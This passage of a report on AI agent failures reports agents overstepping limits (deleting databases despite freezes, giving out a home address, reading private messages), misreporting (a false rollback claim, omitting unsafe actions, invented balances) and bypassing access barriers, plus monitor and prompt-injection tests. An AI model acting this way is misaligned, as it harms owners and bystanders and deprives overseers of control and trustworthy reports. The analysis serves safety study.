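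Reuters repeated the access with help from staff at Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies the effects of AI. On an Android phone, Muse took the message text from notifications. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and Apple's tools for people with disabilities. The same requests failed on an iPhone (Constantin, 2026, *'An extreme privacy violation'*). Meta disputes that anyone's permission was missing. Its spokesperson said that Android users must opt in to notification access and that Mac users must confirm their choice a second time in a settings screen (Ma, 2026, *'This seems like an extreme privacy violation'*). Even if that is right, people can grant a permission during setup without realising that it gives access to their private messages.

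Another case is harder to explain. An employee who used Muse for fishing weather and tide times received an unprompted message with two bank balances, $2,722.58 at Capital One and $5,899.57 at Charles Schwab. He had never discussed banking with the agent and feared the balances were someone else's. Other employees received messages about product orders they had not placed and a childcare request they had not made. Muse may have leaked this information from other users' accounts or invented it. Invented information would not violate anyone's privacy, but a user might still act on a false balance.

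Paul could not establish which it was. A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told colleagues that built-in prompts push the agent to contact users between sessions, and that it appeared to be inventing messages in response. Meta's spokesperson called the cases "isolated incidents" and said the apparent mix-ups were inventions, many of which the company had already dealt with. Ma writes that the messages were "confirmed as hallucinations", but cites only Meta's explanation. Employees use different versions of Muse from the public's, so their posts are a poor guide to how often customers encounter the same faults.

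### Sales, purchases and money

In late September 2026, Matt Robb, a consumer technology reviewer in Toronto, asked Muse to handle enquiries about a keyboard he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. He entered his address as the pickup location. When Muse asked for permission to send messages, he chose "Allow Always" over "Allow One Time".

Bot Mutiny's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Shared a Seller's Home Address* (2026) summarises the Guardian's account of the buyer's side. A man named Usman asked whether the keyboard was available, agreed a price with Muse, which he took to be Robb, and received the address. He arrived several hours later with his wife and daughter and texted that he was there. Muse replied "yep I'm here!", although Robb was out. Usman left after 20 minutes, and an hour later Muse apologised in Robb's name for missing him. Robb himself first messaged Usman 24 hours later.

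Robb had expected Muse to ask again before it accepted an offer. After he reviewed the activity with Meta, he learned that his standing permission covered a reply template containing his address, according to EconoTimes' *Meta's Muse Arranged a Pickup After Seller Allowed Marketplace Replies* (2026). David Singleton, a Meta executive, said the company's review had found "no breach of privacy controls". Robb said Meta planned to make the permission prompt clearer. In the meantime, he told Muse to stop giving out the address and asked friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five people.

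Muse has a monitor called Sentinel. According to SiliconANGLE, it checks everything leaving the user's virtual machine against policies the user has approved, and prompts the user only when no policy applies. Robb's "Allow Always" appears to have created such a policy. If so, Sentinel could have worked as designed and still let every reply through, because a monitor that checks only for permission will miss unwanted actions that the user has already permitted.

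Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reports that Meta's executives explained this design at the launch by saying that people who must approve every small action start to approve reflexively. Muse therefore asks about more sensitive actions and lets lower-risk tasks proceed once the user has authorised them. But the same kind of action can be trivial or serious depending on its content. Messaging a buyer carries little risk if the agent only confirms that a keyboard is still available, but much more if it gives out a home address.

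Robb lost no money. Confirmed losses from consumer agents are scarce. The closest case is an employee's post saying that Muse booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Constantin doesn't give the price or say whether the employee got the money back. The Information's *Meta's Muse Agent Almost Cost Me $414* takes its title from a reporter's near miss.

Reported losses may be few partly because some companies do not let agents handle money. Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, has said the bank will not let agents act in customers' accounts, and Amazon does not let Muse shop on its site, according to Ma. A short list of losses is weak evidence that agents are safe if they often lack the riskiest access.

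Agents doing real work have cost more. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), a report from the security company Cyera, describes several kinds of loss. A coding agent that kept retrying a task spent $4,200 in three hours. A trading agent lost 62% of its allocated capital in 17 days, though a losing trade is not in itself a failure. A user told Claude Code to close one cryptocurrency position, and it moved about 1,446 USDT, a token meant to be worth one dollar, between two of the user's wallets. The transfer went beyond the instruction, but the money still belonged to the user.

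A spending limit would have contained the first of these losses even without a way to detect the failure. It would have helped less in the third case, where the agent only moved money between its owner's accounts.

### Files and production databases

In September 2026, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The post has since disappeared, so TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes the deletion as alleged. If the report is accurate, the agent deleted about 470 files a second, and a person who saw the first deletion would have had little chance of saving the rest.

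Halamish and Tokarev describe another case, taken from a complaint on the software site GitHub, in which a user left Claude Code unattended for about 40 minutes. It reportedly deleted large parts of a Windows drive, including user profiles, applications and project files.

Better-known incidents have involved companies' databases. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent had deleted his production database after he had forbidden any changes. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent then told him that a rollback, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. He tried one anyway and recovered the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would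 automatically separate development and production databases.

The agent's false statement about the rollback was a second failure, separate from the deletion, because Lemkin might have given up on recoverable data if he had believed it. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part I* notes that OWASP, a non-profit that catalogues software security risks, lists the Replit incident among those that involved no attacker.

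PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, suffered worse damage in April 2026. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor was supposed to work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. It ran into a credential problem and sent a command to the live system that deleted the production database and the backups within nine seconds.

Mallett (2026) reports in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database* that the outage lasted 30 hours and that rental firms could not reach their bookings or customer records. Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, said the agent had broken a rule against taking destructive or irreversible actions without explicit permission. Mallett writes that PocketOS recovered its data two days later, but also quotes Crane as saying three months of reservations were gone. Halamish and Tokarev say the recovery relied partly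 on a three-month-old backup stored elsewhere and that some recent data was permanently lost.

Lemkin's agent and Crane's agent at PocketOS both deleted a live database despite a written rule. The damage differed because Lemkin still had a usable earlier version, while Crane's agent could also delete the most recent backups. If PocketOS had kept a backup that the agent's credentials couldn't reach, it would have had a shorter interruption instead of permanently losing some of its data.

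### Who found the failures

The table sets out the main cases. A dash marks a point that remains unclear.

| Case and access | What the agent did | Who noticed, and when | Undone? | Who bore the loss | Company's reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, February 2026: main inbox, with ability to delete | Deleted more than 200 emails after an instruction to wait | The owner, while it was happening | — | The owner | — |
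| Muse and Signal, November 2026: phone notifications | Read a private message and sent a reminder about it | The user, when the reminder arrived | Nobody can undo the reading | The user and her sister | "Isolated incidents"; users grant the permission |
| Muse and bank balances, November 2026: no bank access granted | Gave balances that were not the user's | The user, on reading the message | Nothing to undo if invented | — | Many such messages were inventions, since addressed |
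| Muse and Airbnb, reported November 2026: — | Booked a non-refundable stay | The user; time unclear | — | — | "Isolated incidents" |
| Muse on Marketplace, September 2026: standing permission to reply | Agreed a sale, gave out an address and claimed the seller was home | The buyer found nobody there; the seller learned within about a day | No | Seller and buyer | No breach of controls; clearer prompt planned |
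| Claude Code, September 2026: files of a live project | Reportedly deleted 48,218 files | The developer; time unclear | — | The developer | — |
| Replit, July 2025: production database | Deleted it during a freeze and wrongly said a rollback would fail | The user; time unclear | Yes | The user, mostly in time | Called it unacceptable; separated test and live databases |
| PocketOS, April 2026: credentials for the live system | Deleted the database and backups | —; outage followed a nine-second deletion | Partly, after about two days | PocketOS and its customers | — |

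In every case where the discoverer is known, a person found the failure, and no account credits an automated detector with raising the first alarm. But incident reports overrepresent failures that detectors missed or that happened where no detector was running, because a payment or deletion that a detector stops in time is unlikely to be reported. These cases also can't show how often detectors miss failures, since the accounts describe a real-time monitor for only one agent in the table, Muse.

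Incident reports show that noticing a failure is often not enough. Yue noticed quickly but could not stop the agent from where she was. At PocketOS, the deletion took nine seconds, less time than most people need to read an alert and act on it. An alarm sent to the owner's phone would not have helped in either case. For actions this fast, the monitor has to halt the agent automatically, or the system has to refuse the command.

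In Usman's Marketplace case, by contrast, several hours passed between the agreement and his arrival, long enough for even a slow warning to work, but nobody warned Robb. Accounts differ on how Robb learned of the visit. Sood (2026), in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents*, writes that Muse told him about it afterwards. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, Robb said he never received any notice of the sale or the meeting. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta’s Muse AI surprises users* adds that the buyer had driven for half an hour.

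Three of the owners had given instructions that forbade the action, but their agents still held credentials that allowed it. Yue told her agent to wait, Lemkin declared a freeze, and PocketOS had a rule against destructive commands. In the Signal and Marketplace cases, the software had permission, but the owners had not understood how much that permission covered. A permission check would help in the first group only if the permissions matched the instructions, and it would not help in the second.

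The losses fell mainly on owners and on people who had never chosen an agent, such as Usman, the employee's sister and the rental firms' customers. According to Paul, Meta's terms of service hold users responsible for what Muse does. Some of these losses are also harder to undo than file deletions. *An AI agent sent a stranger to a man's house* (Sataua, 2026) quotes Ebrahim Bagheri, a professor at the University of Toronto, who said that users can withdraw an agent's access but there is "no taking back" data it has already seen.

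Companies changed their products after the publicity. Replit separated its databases, and Meta promised a clearer prompt. Apple gave people more control over agents' use of data after a columnist at Inc. magazine accused Muse of reading private chats on his Mac. This supports the argument that some failures are discovered only through use, but it also means that users bore the consequences of those failures first. Meta had delayed Muse in April to make it more secure. At the launch, Vishal Shah, a Meta vice-president, told Paul that it was "impossible to say" there would never be a mistake.

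### Single accounts and agents' explanations

Most of these cases rest on one person's description, and repetition can make that description look better supported than it is. Yue's post led to four reports. TechBriefly wrote that the agent had deleted more than 200 emails, Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* said "hundreds", Goldman said an entire inbox, and Axios said files from her Mac. Because all four go back to the same post, they count as one piece of evidence.

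Some of the evidence comes from the agents' own accounts. When asked to explain its behaviour, the PocketOS agent produced what Crane called "a written confession", listing the rules it had broken and saying that it should have asked first. Muse wrote to Robb that it had wrongly treated his pickup address and his approval of automatic replies as permission to share the address, and added, "I never asked for consent."

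An agent's explanation of its own actions is less informative than it sounds. The language model writes it after the event, from the question and whatever record it still has. If the record is complete, the explanation may list the actions correctly, but the reason it gives for them may just be one that fits the question. In Robb's case, Muse's text amounted to an admission that it had exceeded its permission, but Meta's review concluded that it had not. Meta had an interest in that conclusion, so an outsider would need the logs to tell which account is right.

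In the first days after the incident, Sood rightly pointed out that Robb's screenshots could not show whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or acted within them. The evidence in the Signal case is stronger because Reuters and its partners reproduced the access themselves. Their test showed that Muse could read Signal messages through notifications, though it did not establish exactly what happened on the employee's phone.

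### What the counts leave out

Individual cases are little guide to how often AI systems fail, so some researchers have tried to count incidents. In May 2026 Halamish and Tokarev reported collecting 7,246 records of AI incidents from September 2023 onwards. Their sources included the AI Incident Database, trackers run by the OECD, the security press and discussion threads. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to clean and sort the records, then reviewed the results by hand, which left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses. They highlight 188 of these in which an AI system harmed an organisation without any outside attacker.

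The figure of 188 is less exact than it seems. Halamish and Tokarev define it in one place as cases that caused direct harm without an attacker, and in another as cases that involved corporate production environments. They list 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of real-world damage, but do not explain why these three categories add up to 218 rather than 188 or 344.

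Some of the examples do not involve an agent with account access. The service disruption category includes robotaxis that stopped and stranded their passengers. One data exposure came from a customer service system at Sears whose records were stored in a public database, a mistake that could have happened without any AI. Some incidents may also be counted more than once. Halamish and Tokarev mention three separate incidents in which an agent caught in a loop ran up a bill of exactly $47,000, which may be a coincidence or one story that changed as people retold it.

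Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is also part of a series about a problem that the company is tackling with a new product, Agent Guardian. This commercial interest gives Cyera a reason to define damage broadly, so the figure of 188 is best treated as a security vendor's estimate. The interest does not make the incidents false, and readers can look up several of them on GitHub.

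The AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near harms, numbers incidents separately from the reports about them. By September 2026, its newest incident was number 1,697 and its newest report was number 7,977, or between four and five reports per incident if few numbers are unused. Halamish and Tokarev call their 7,246 items both "records" and "cases", and don't say whether two articles about one event count once or twice. If each article counts separately, the number of events could be several times smaller than 7,246.

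The database has a page for each incident with links to its sources, so outsiders can check which incidents are included. But its scope is much broader than account access, so its total cannot confirm or refute Cyera's. The five incidents on its front page in September 2026 were two cases of American police officers using licence-plate readers to follow people they knew, a medical transcription tool that added a false mention of drug use to a patient's record, fake sexual images of a neighbour, and a knife attack planned with ChatGPT. None involved an agent with access to its user's accounts.

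In the OECD's monitor, another of Cyera's sources, a single entry can cover events at many companies or no event at all. OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (2026) records a security company's warnings about agents and states that the article reports no actual harm. OECD's *AI Agents Cause Security Incidents and Raise Corporate Risk Concerns* (2025) is a single entry for a survey by the vendor SailPoint, in which 80% of companies using agents had seen unexpected behaviour.

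Halamish and Tokarev also found a steep rise in publicly reported cases, with only 27 from January to November 2025 and then a sudden jump starting in December. They attribute the jump to the spread of more autonomous coding agents, which is plausible. But the number of failures can rise even as agents become more reliable. If the number of tasks grew twentyfold and failures grew tenfold, the failure rate would halve. Greater press interest could also raise the number of reported cases even if the agents hadn't changed.

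Many other failures are never counted. Halamish and Tokarev think that exposed secrets and excessive permissions are badly under-reported, because companies can fix them quietly or fail to notice them. Their own categories fit this suspicion. Deleted files and code account for 65 of the 137 cases of real-world damage, while silent corruption, such as invented records or false test results, accounts for 23. A wrong figure in a ledger may go unnoticed for years, which is unlikely with a missing database that every customer can see is gone. Silent failures therefore probably make up a smaller share of the collection than of all failures.

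According to Claw Times, a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, a security industry group, and the company Token Security found that 65% of organisations had experienced at least one cybersecurity incident caused by AI agents in the previous year, and that 35% of incidents led to financial loss. The survey doesn't provide a failure rate, because it counts an organisation with one incident in a million tasks the same as an organisation with one in ten.

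Suppose, hypothetically, that 10 million people had set up Muse and 100 of its serious failures had become public. If every serious failure became public, the rate would be one for every 100,000 people. If only one in 1,000 did, the rate would be one for every 100 people. Readers could not tell from the published cases alone which rate was correct.

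## What controlled tests show about agents

In a controlled test, researchers choose the tasks and record every run, so they can calculate what share of attempts fail. Nobody can calculate this rate from published incidents. The rate is specific to the tasks, models and permissions tested, and how well it applies to an agent with access to a real mailbox depends on how closely the test resembles those conditions.

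### Ordinary errors and unsafe workarounds

When a website is down or a file is missing, an agent must either stop or look for another way. In *Agent Meltdowns*, four Cornell University researchers (Jha, Triedman and colleagues, 2026) tested what agents do next. They use the term "accidental meltdown" for unsafe or harmful behaviour that follows an ordinary error when nobody is attacking the agent.

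Researchers ran agents in containers, isolated environments that behave like separate computers, and introduced one of seven errors into each run. The requests were harmless, such as summarising a file in two sentences. The main experiments covered four harnesses, including OpenAI's Codex, and eight models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, among them GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4. A small pilot added Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

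Of 2,000 runs with an error, 1,297, or 64.85%, contained at least one unsafe behaviour of medium or high severity. The rate depended heavily on the error:

| Error | Runs | Share with medium- or high-severity behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Website limits repeated requests | 180 | 91.7% |
| File needs administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| File is missing | 180 | 80.6% |
| Agent lacks permission to read a file | 180 | 80.0% |
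| Web page does not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Web page lacks some requested details | 180 | 14.4% |
| Program needs a missing component | 180 | 10.6% |
| Pilot with Claude Opus 4.8, four of these errors | 80 | 66% |

The headline figure therefore depends on the mix of errors, and it applies only to tasks that hit an error. When the researchers graded 406 successful runs without an error, they found one medium-severity behaviour and none of high severity.

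Across all models, agents left about half of the medium- and high-severity behaviours out of their final reports to the user. Some of the omitted behaviours were only plans or failed attempts, but agents also left out 41% of the behaviours they had carried out successfully. One agent that could not download a data file mistook a search engine's page for the data and analysed that instead. It presented the analysis as a success, so a user who read only the report would have had no reason to look further.

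Another agent could not download a data file because the website kept blocking its requests. It searched for copies, found the site owner's CV, and emailed the owner to ask for the file. The email tool was simulated, so nobody received the message. With write access to a real mailbox, the agent would have emailed a stranger in the user's name.

### How the researchers graded severity

The AI model GPT-5.4 mini checked the record of each run for 13 kinds of behaviour that the researchers had defined. It rated a behaviour low if its scope was narrow or its risk negligible, medium if the risk was broader, and high if it had substantial consequences for privacy, security, safety or outsiders. Each behaviour also had its own rules. For example, preparing an unsolicited email counted as medium, and sending one to ask for access counted as high.

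The 64.85% therefore includes some plans and blocked attempts. In the GPT-5 runs, between 74% and 98% of planned behaviours led to an attempt, depending on the harness, and between 58% and 85% of attempts succeeded.

It also includes actions that some owners would welcome. In one scenario, the user asks for a value from a protected file. An agent that uses the administrator rights available to it to read the file and report the value receives a high severity rating. Whether this is a failure depends on whether the owner meant the agent to use those rights. One run was a much clearer failure because the agent needed only one value but displayed all the computer's environment settings to get it, including an unrelated secret key.

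Human experts checked 260 of the GPT-5 behaviours and agreed with the AI grader on the kind of behaviour in 96.5% of cases and on severity in 89.2%. The researchers had rewritten their severity rules after an earlier check went badly. They also gave 150 of the flagged runs to a second model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which agreed in 82% of them that a meltdown had occurred. If that sample is typical and the original grader was wrong in every disputed case, the overall share would fall from about 65% to about 53%. Grading errors could therefore change the figure, but they are unlikely to account for most of it.

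### More capable models and longer reasoning

Greater capability did not make the agents safe. Five of the 13 behaviours became steadily more common both from GPT-4o through GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, and from the smallest version of GPT-5.4 to the largest. These were searching the local computer, probing websites, reading unrelated files, getting around limits on remote access, and weakening the security of connections. All five take some technical skill, so a weaker model may avoid them only because it cannot do them. The other eight showed no steady rise, and most models had just 84 error runs per harness, so the trend is only suggestive.

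Longer reasoning did not help either. Jha and colleagues ran GPT-5 at four levels of reasoning effort and found meltdowns at every level. At higher levels, GPT-5 generally made more attempts to get around access limits and to gain administrator rights.

Newer OpenAI models also reported a smaller share of their unsafe behaviours. GPT-5 reported 74.2% of those it had completed, compared with 41.6% for GPT-5.2 and 44.0% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than the two newer OpenAI models, leaving out 32% of all its medium- and high-severity behaviours.

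The harness also affected how agents failed, so testing a model doesn't fully test a product built on it. In tests that all used GPT-5, the Codex harness produced 94 of the 110 false or unsupported claims, while a harness called HAL produced 111 of the 192 cases of contacting outsiders or preparing to do so.

Limiting the length of runs would be a crude remedy. Unsafe runs tended to be longer, and stopping every run after three steps would have prevented 70% of the meltdowns, but it would also have cut short half of the successful runs without errors.

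### Twenty researchers and six agents

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, used a much more realistic setting. They gave six OpenClaw agents live email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands. Each agent had its own virtual machine and unrestricted use of its tools, and could rewrite its own instructions. Four agents used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers tried to make the agents fail.

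The paper describes eleven case studies of failure, several involving email. In one, a researcher who did not own the agent asked it to delete a message containing a fictional password. The agent had no tool for deleting messages, so it reset its entire local email setup and reported that the secret was gone. The message was still in the online mailbox, and the owner had to reinstall the email software.

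On another occasion, the same agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that person, followed by the full text of nine. A different agent refused a direct request for a Social Security number, but when the researcher asked for the whole email, it disclosed that number and a bank account number. The agent had apparently learned to refuse direct questions about sensitive information without protecting the information in other responses.

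These cases show that such failures can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues write that they did not set out "to statistically estimate failure rates". The participants were looking for weaknesses and could try another approach whenever one failed, and the paper presents a selection of the results. A leak would make the same case study whether it took five attempts or five hundred. The agents also resisted some attempts, including a request for help with forging emails.

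Several of the failures occurred because the agents took instructions from people other than their owners. Accepting commands only from a signed-in owner would prevent some of these failures, but an agent that reads email still receives text from strangers.

### Success once and success every time

An agent can complete a task one day and fail it the next, because models generate text partly at random and websites change. Researchers therefore measure both pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed. Pass^k is usually more relevant to account access, because a successful second attempt does not recover money that the first attempt sent to the wrong person.

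An agent's chance of succeeding at least once in several attempts can differ widely from its chance of succeeding every time. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds at rebooking a flight 70% of the time. Over three attempts, these chances are 97% and 34.3%, respectively.

Even a success rate of 99% leads to frequent failures over many tasks. If an agent succeeds at each task with probability p, and the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure in n tasks is 1 − pⁿ:

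| Success rate per task | At least one failure in 10 tasks | In 100 tasks | In 1,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 65% | over 99.9% | almost certain |
| 99% | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

An owner who gives a 99% reliable agent ten tasks a day should expect about three failures a month. If 2.5 million people, roughly the number who used Muse on a given day in October, each gave such an agent one task, about 25,000 of those tasks would fail that day. Most of the failures might be trivial, such as an unfinished search, but a failure rate that sounds excellent for one task can be poor for a mass-market product.

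Real failures tend to cluster on particular tasks rather than occur independently. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran agents repeatedly on OSWorld, a standard set of desktop and web tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 70.2% of runs. If every task had been equally difficult, it would have solved about 35% of them three times out of three, but it did so for 61.2%.

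Some failures are easier to find in advance because they cluster on the same tasks, so an owner can try a task and stop delegating it if the agent always fails. The dangerous tasks are those that go well in a trial and badly later, as happened with Summer Yue's inbox, and they were common in these tests. An agent using GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs but only about 36% in all ten, so it succeeded in some runs and failed in others on about 42% of the tasks.

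Vague instructions explain part of this. When Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the tasks to state exactly what counted as success, the share of tasks that GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Cosmetic changes to the computer's environment lowered Claude's share from 61.2% to 55.7%. Reducing the randomness in output helped two smaller models but made a third model worse.

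Consistency has improved more slowly than accuracy. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* compared 15 models released over about two years, running each task five times. It scored how consistent the outcomes on a task were as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, while one that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36. The paper's measure of overall reliability also covers robustness to changed conditions and the accuracy of an agent's stated confidence. Overall reliability rose moderately in simulated airline customer service and hardly at all on general assistant tasks. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

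In the airline tests, every model's most common breach of the rules was a wrong charge or refund. The newest models broke the rules least often, and severe breaches were rare. However, the researchers used only 26 airline tasks, after leaving out 24 that contained errors, and an AI model judged the breaches.

Some newer models are still inconsistent. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) tests multi-stage data analysis with tasks grouped as "go", "divert" and "stop". In the "divert" group, 11 of 13 agents solved no task on all three attempts, and the best agent did so on 11% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, was consistent in the "stop" group, where it solved each task on either all three attempts or none.

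An agent can also have the correct rule and still break it. *Context2Agent Bench* (Devanathan, E and colleagues, 2026) simulated 15,571 customer support conversations and used fixed checks rather than an AI grader to decide whether each one succeeded. Most failures occurred even though the agent already had the rule it needed. Similarly, written prohibitions did not prevent the deletions at Replit and PocketOS. In the simulations, every model also had severe failures when customers corrected themselves partway through.

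Repeated testing costs money, and rare failures take many runs to find. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends extra runs where results vary or mistakes have greater consequences. As a rule of thumb, if n independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would therefore take about 30,000 runs without a failure.

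### Prompt injection and harmful actions in newer models

AI companies publish system cards, documents that describe the safety tests they ran on a model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the most relevant to current products because Dots launched on that model and the card has an appendix about them.

GPT-6 Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, up from 96.23% for an earlier model. Gray Swan, a company that attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, ran an outside test that allowed up to 15 attempts at each scenario. At least one attempt succeeded in an estimated 8.5% of scenarios, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan's figure is a better guide to the risk from a persistent attacker, who can easily send more than one email.

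OpenAI also tested Dots with simulated mailboxes. In each of 100 runs, a Dot received 500 emails, 166 of which were attacks, and none of the 16,600 attacks succeeded. By the rule of thumb, 100 runs without a successful attack are still consistent with a success rate of up to 3% per mailbox. Another AI system, which kept refining its attacks, also failed in a further 2,638 attempts. Human testers did find weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and asked for confirmation. OpenAI revised the rules for confirmation and retested some of the cases. It acknowledges that known vulnerabilities remain but judges that most are difficult to exploit.

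Agents can also do harm without an attacker. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with email, messaging, sales and other software. Ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions made mistakes likely, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which tells the model when to stop and ask the user.

| Harmful outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol, no policy | GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | GPT-6 Astra, no policy | GPT-6 Astra, with policy |
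|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Private data sent out | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Unauthorised message | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The absence of destructive actions is encouraging, given the deleted databases of 2025 and 2026. Unauthorised payments and leaks of private data are more concerning, because each still occurred in more than 4% of cases with the confirmation policy in place. The policy did not reduce leaks from GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI designed the tasks to provoke mistakes, so everyday rates should be lower, but the tests do not show how much lower.

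The test most similar to the Cornell experiment begins just after a model has received a warning or been denied access. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. When the search tool was unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention this in 77.8% of its final answers, compared with 1.6% for GPT-6 Astra. These tests differ too much from those in *Agent Meltdowns* to compare directly, but they suggest that better training can reduce both unsafe workarounds and misleading reports.

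Agents that work for weeks pose another difficulty, because permission for one task may not extend to the next. OpenAI gave Dots a series of related tasks and checked whether they stayed within the limits of each. Moderate breaches, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, occurred in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. OpenAI found no severe breaches. When it withdrew or changed a permission partway through a task, Dots passed 45 of 49 tests, including all 17 in which the change was explicit.

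Newer models are not always safer. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended in coding tasks, a trend that GPT-6 Astra later reversed. A model that resists attackers well can also still go too far on its user's behalf. Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had achieved the best result then seen on a Gray Swan test of prompt injection, but that it still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals.

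### From a test to a real account

Most of these tests measure only how often an agent acts unsafely once it is in a risky situation. The failure rate in everyday use also depends on how often tasks put the agent in such situations and how often the product's safeguards fail to stop the unsafe action.

Suppose that 5% of tasks run into an obstacle and that safeguards stop half of the unsafe actions that follow. Both numbers are invented. At the 65% rate from *Agent Meltdowns*, about 1.6% of tasks would end in an unsafe action, or about five a month for an owner who delegates ten tasks a day. At GPT-6 Astra's 19%, about 0.5% of tasks would, or between one and two a month. If only 1% of tasks ran into an obstacle, both results would be one-fifth as high.

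Some features of the tests exaggerate the danger. Jha and colleagues gave several agents full access to files and commands, although they argue that many users do the same. The agents could not get an answer from the user partway through a task, while a real owner could tell an agent to give up. OpenAI ran many of its tests without the automated checks it uses in its products. Most of the models in *Agent Meltdowns* are older than the one behind Dots, so its rates should not be read as rates for Dots.

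Other features of these tests may make agents look safer than they are. Each run in *Agent Meltdowns* contained only one kind of error, while a real task can combine a missing file, a vague instruction and an expired password. Models also sometimes show signs of recognising a test, and a model that does may behave more carefully than it would with a real customer. OpenAI lists this as a limitation of its own results. Six days after publishing the card, it added a note that observing no failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

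Tests on real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, in which GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The tasks were realistic, but they came from OpenAI staff, who are likely to give clearer instructions and notice mistakes sooner than someone using an agent to manage household bills.

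## How well failures can be detected

An agent that goes wrong in 3% of difficult tasks is much less dangerous if something stops most of its mistakes before they take effect. Researchers have tested many detectors meant to do this. Some catch nearly every failure of a particular kind, while others do no better than chance. A detector that works well on one kind of failure may miss almost all failures of another kind.

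### From record to decision

At each step, the software running the agent logs the text the model wrote, the tool it called, the details it passed to the tool and the result. A detector uses this record to score how closely the step resembles a failure. If the score is above a threshold, the software halts the agent or asks the owner. Otherwise, the agent continues.

Suppose the agent in the earlier example is about to pay the printer, and the detector gives the payment a score of 0.7 because the account number is new. The owner gets an approval prompt if the threshold is 0.6, but the payment goes through without one if the threshold is 0.8.

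Researchers often report a monitor's AUROC, which doesn't depend on the alarm threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen failed run has a higher score than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A monitor with a respectable AUROC can still be useless at a particular threshold. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures*, Dubey (2026) tested a monitor on 1,882 runs that other researchers had collected. Its AUROC was 0.745, but at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, it caught only 4.8% of the failures, about as many as flagging runs at random would.

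### Fixed rules

A fixed rule is a condition that a programmer writes in advance, such as a ban on payments over $500 or a requirement to open an invoice before paying it. A check covers only the details specified in the rule. It takes almost no time or computing power, so software can apply the rule to every step.

Dubey tested rules for detecting failures in agents that had to gather figures with tools and report a total. One rule recalculated the total from the tools' results, and another checked whether the agent had made every tool call the task required. The recalculation alone caught 60% of failures, and the two rules together caught 96%, with no false alarms in 63 successful runs. A statistical monitor caught 54% of the same failures and raised 11 false alarms.

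Dubey wrote the rules after inspecting failures in that set of runs, which gave the rules an advantage there. In 120 new runs with the rules unchanged, the recalculation alone caught 54% of failures and both rules together caught 93%, again with no false alarms in 64 successful runs. By the rule of thumb for repeated tests, the false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%, even with no false alarms in 127 successful runs across both sets.

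Another rule checked whether each tool result had a form the tool could have produced. It flagged none of 1,825 healthy runs and caught 46% of the runs in which Dubey corrupted the material the agent was working from. Nearly all its alarms came within one step of the corruption.

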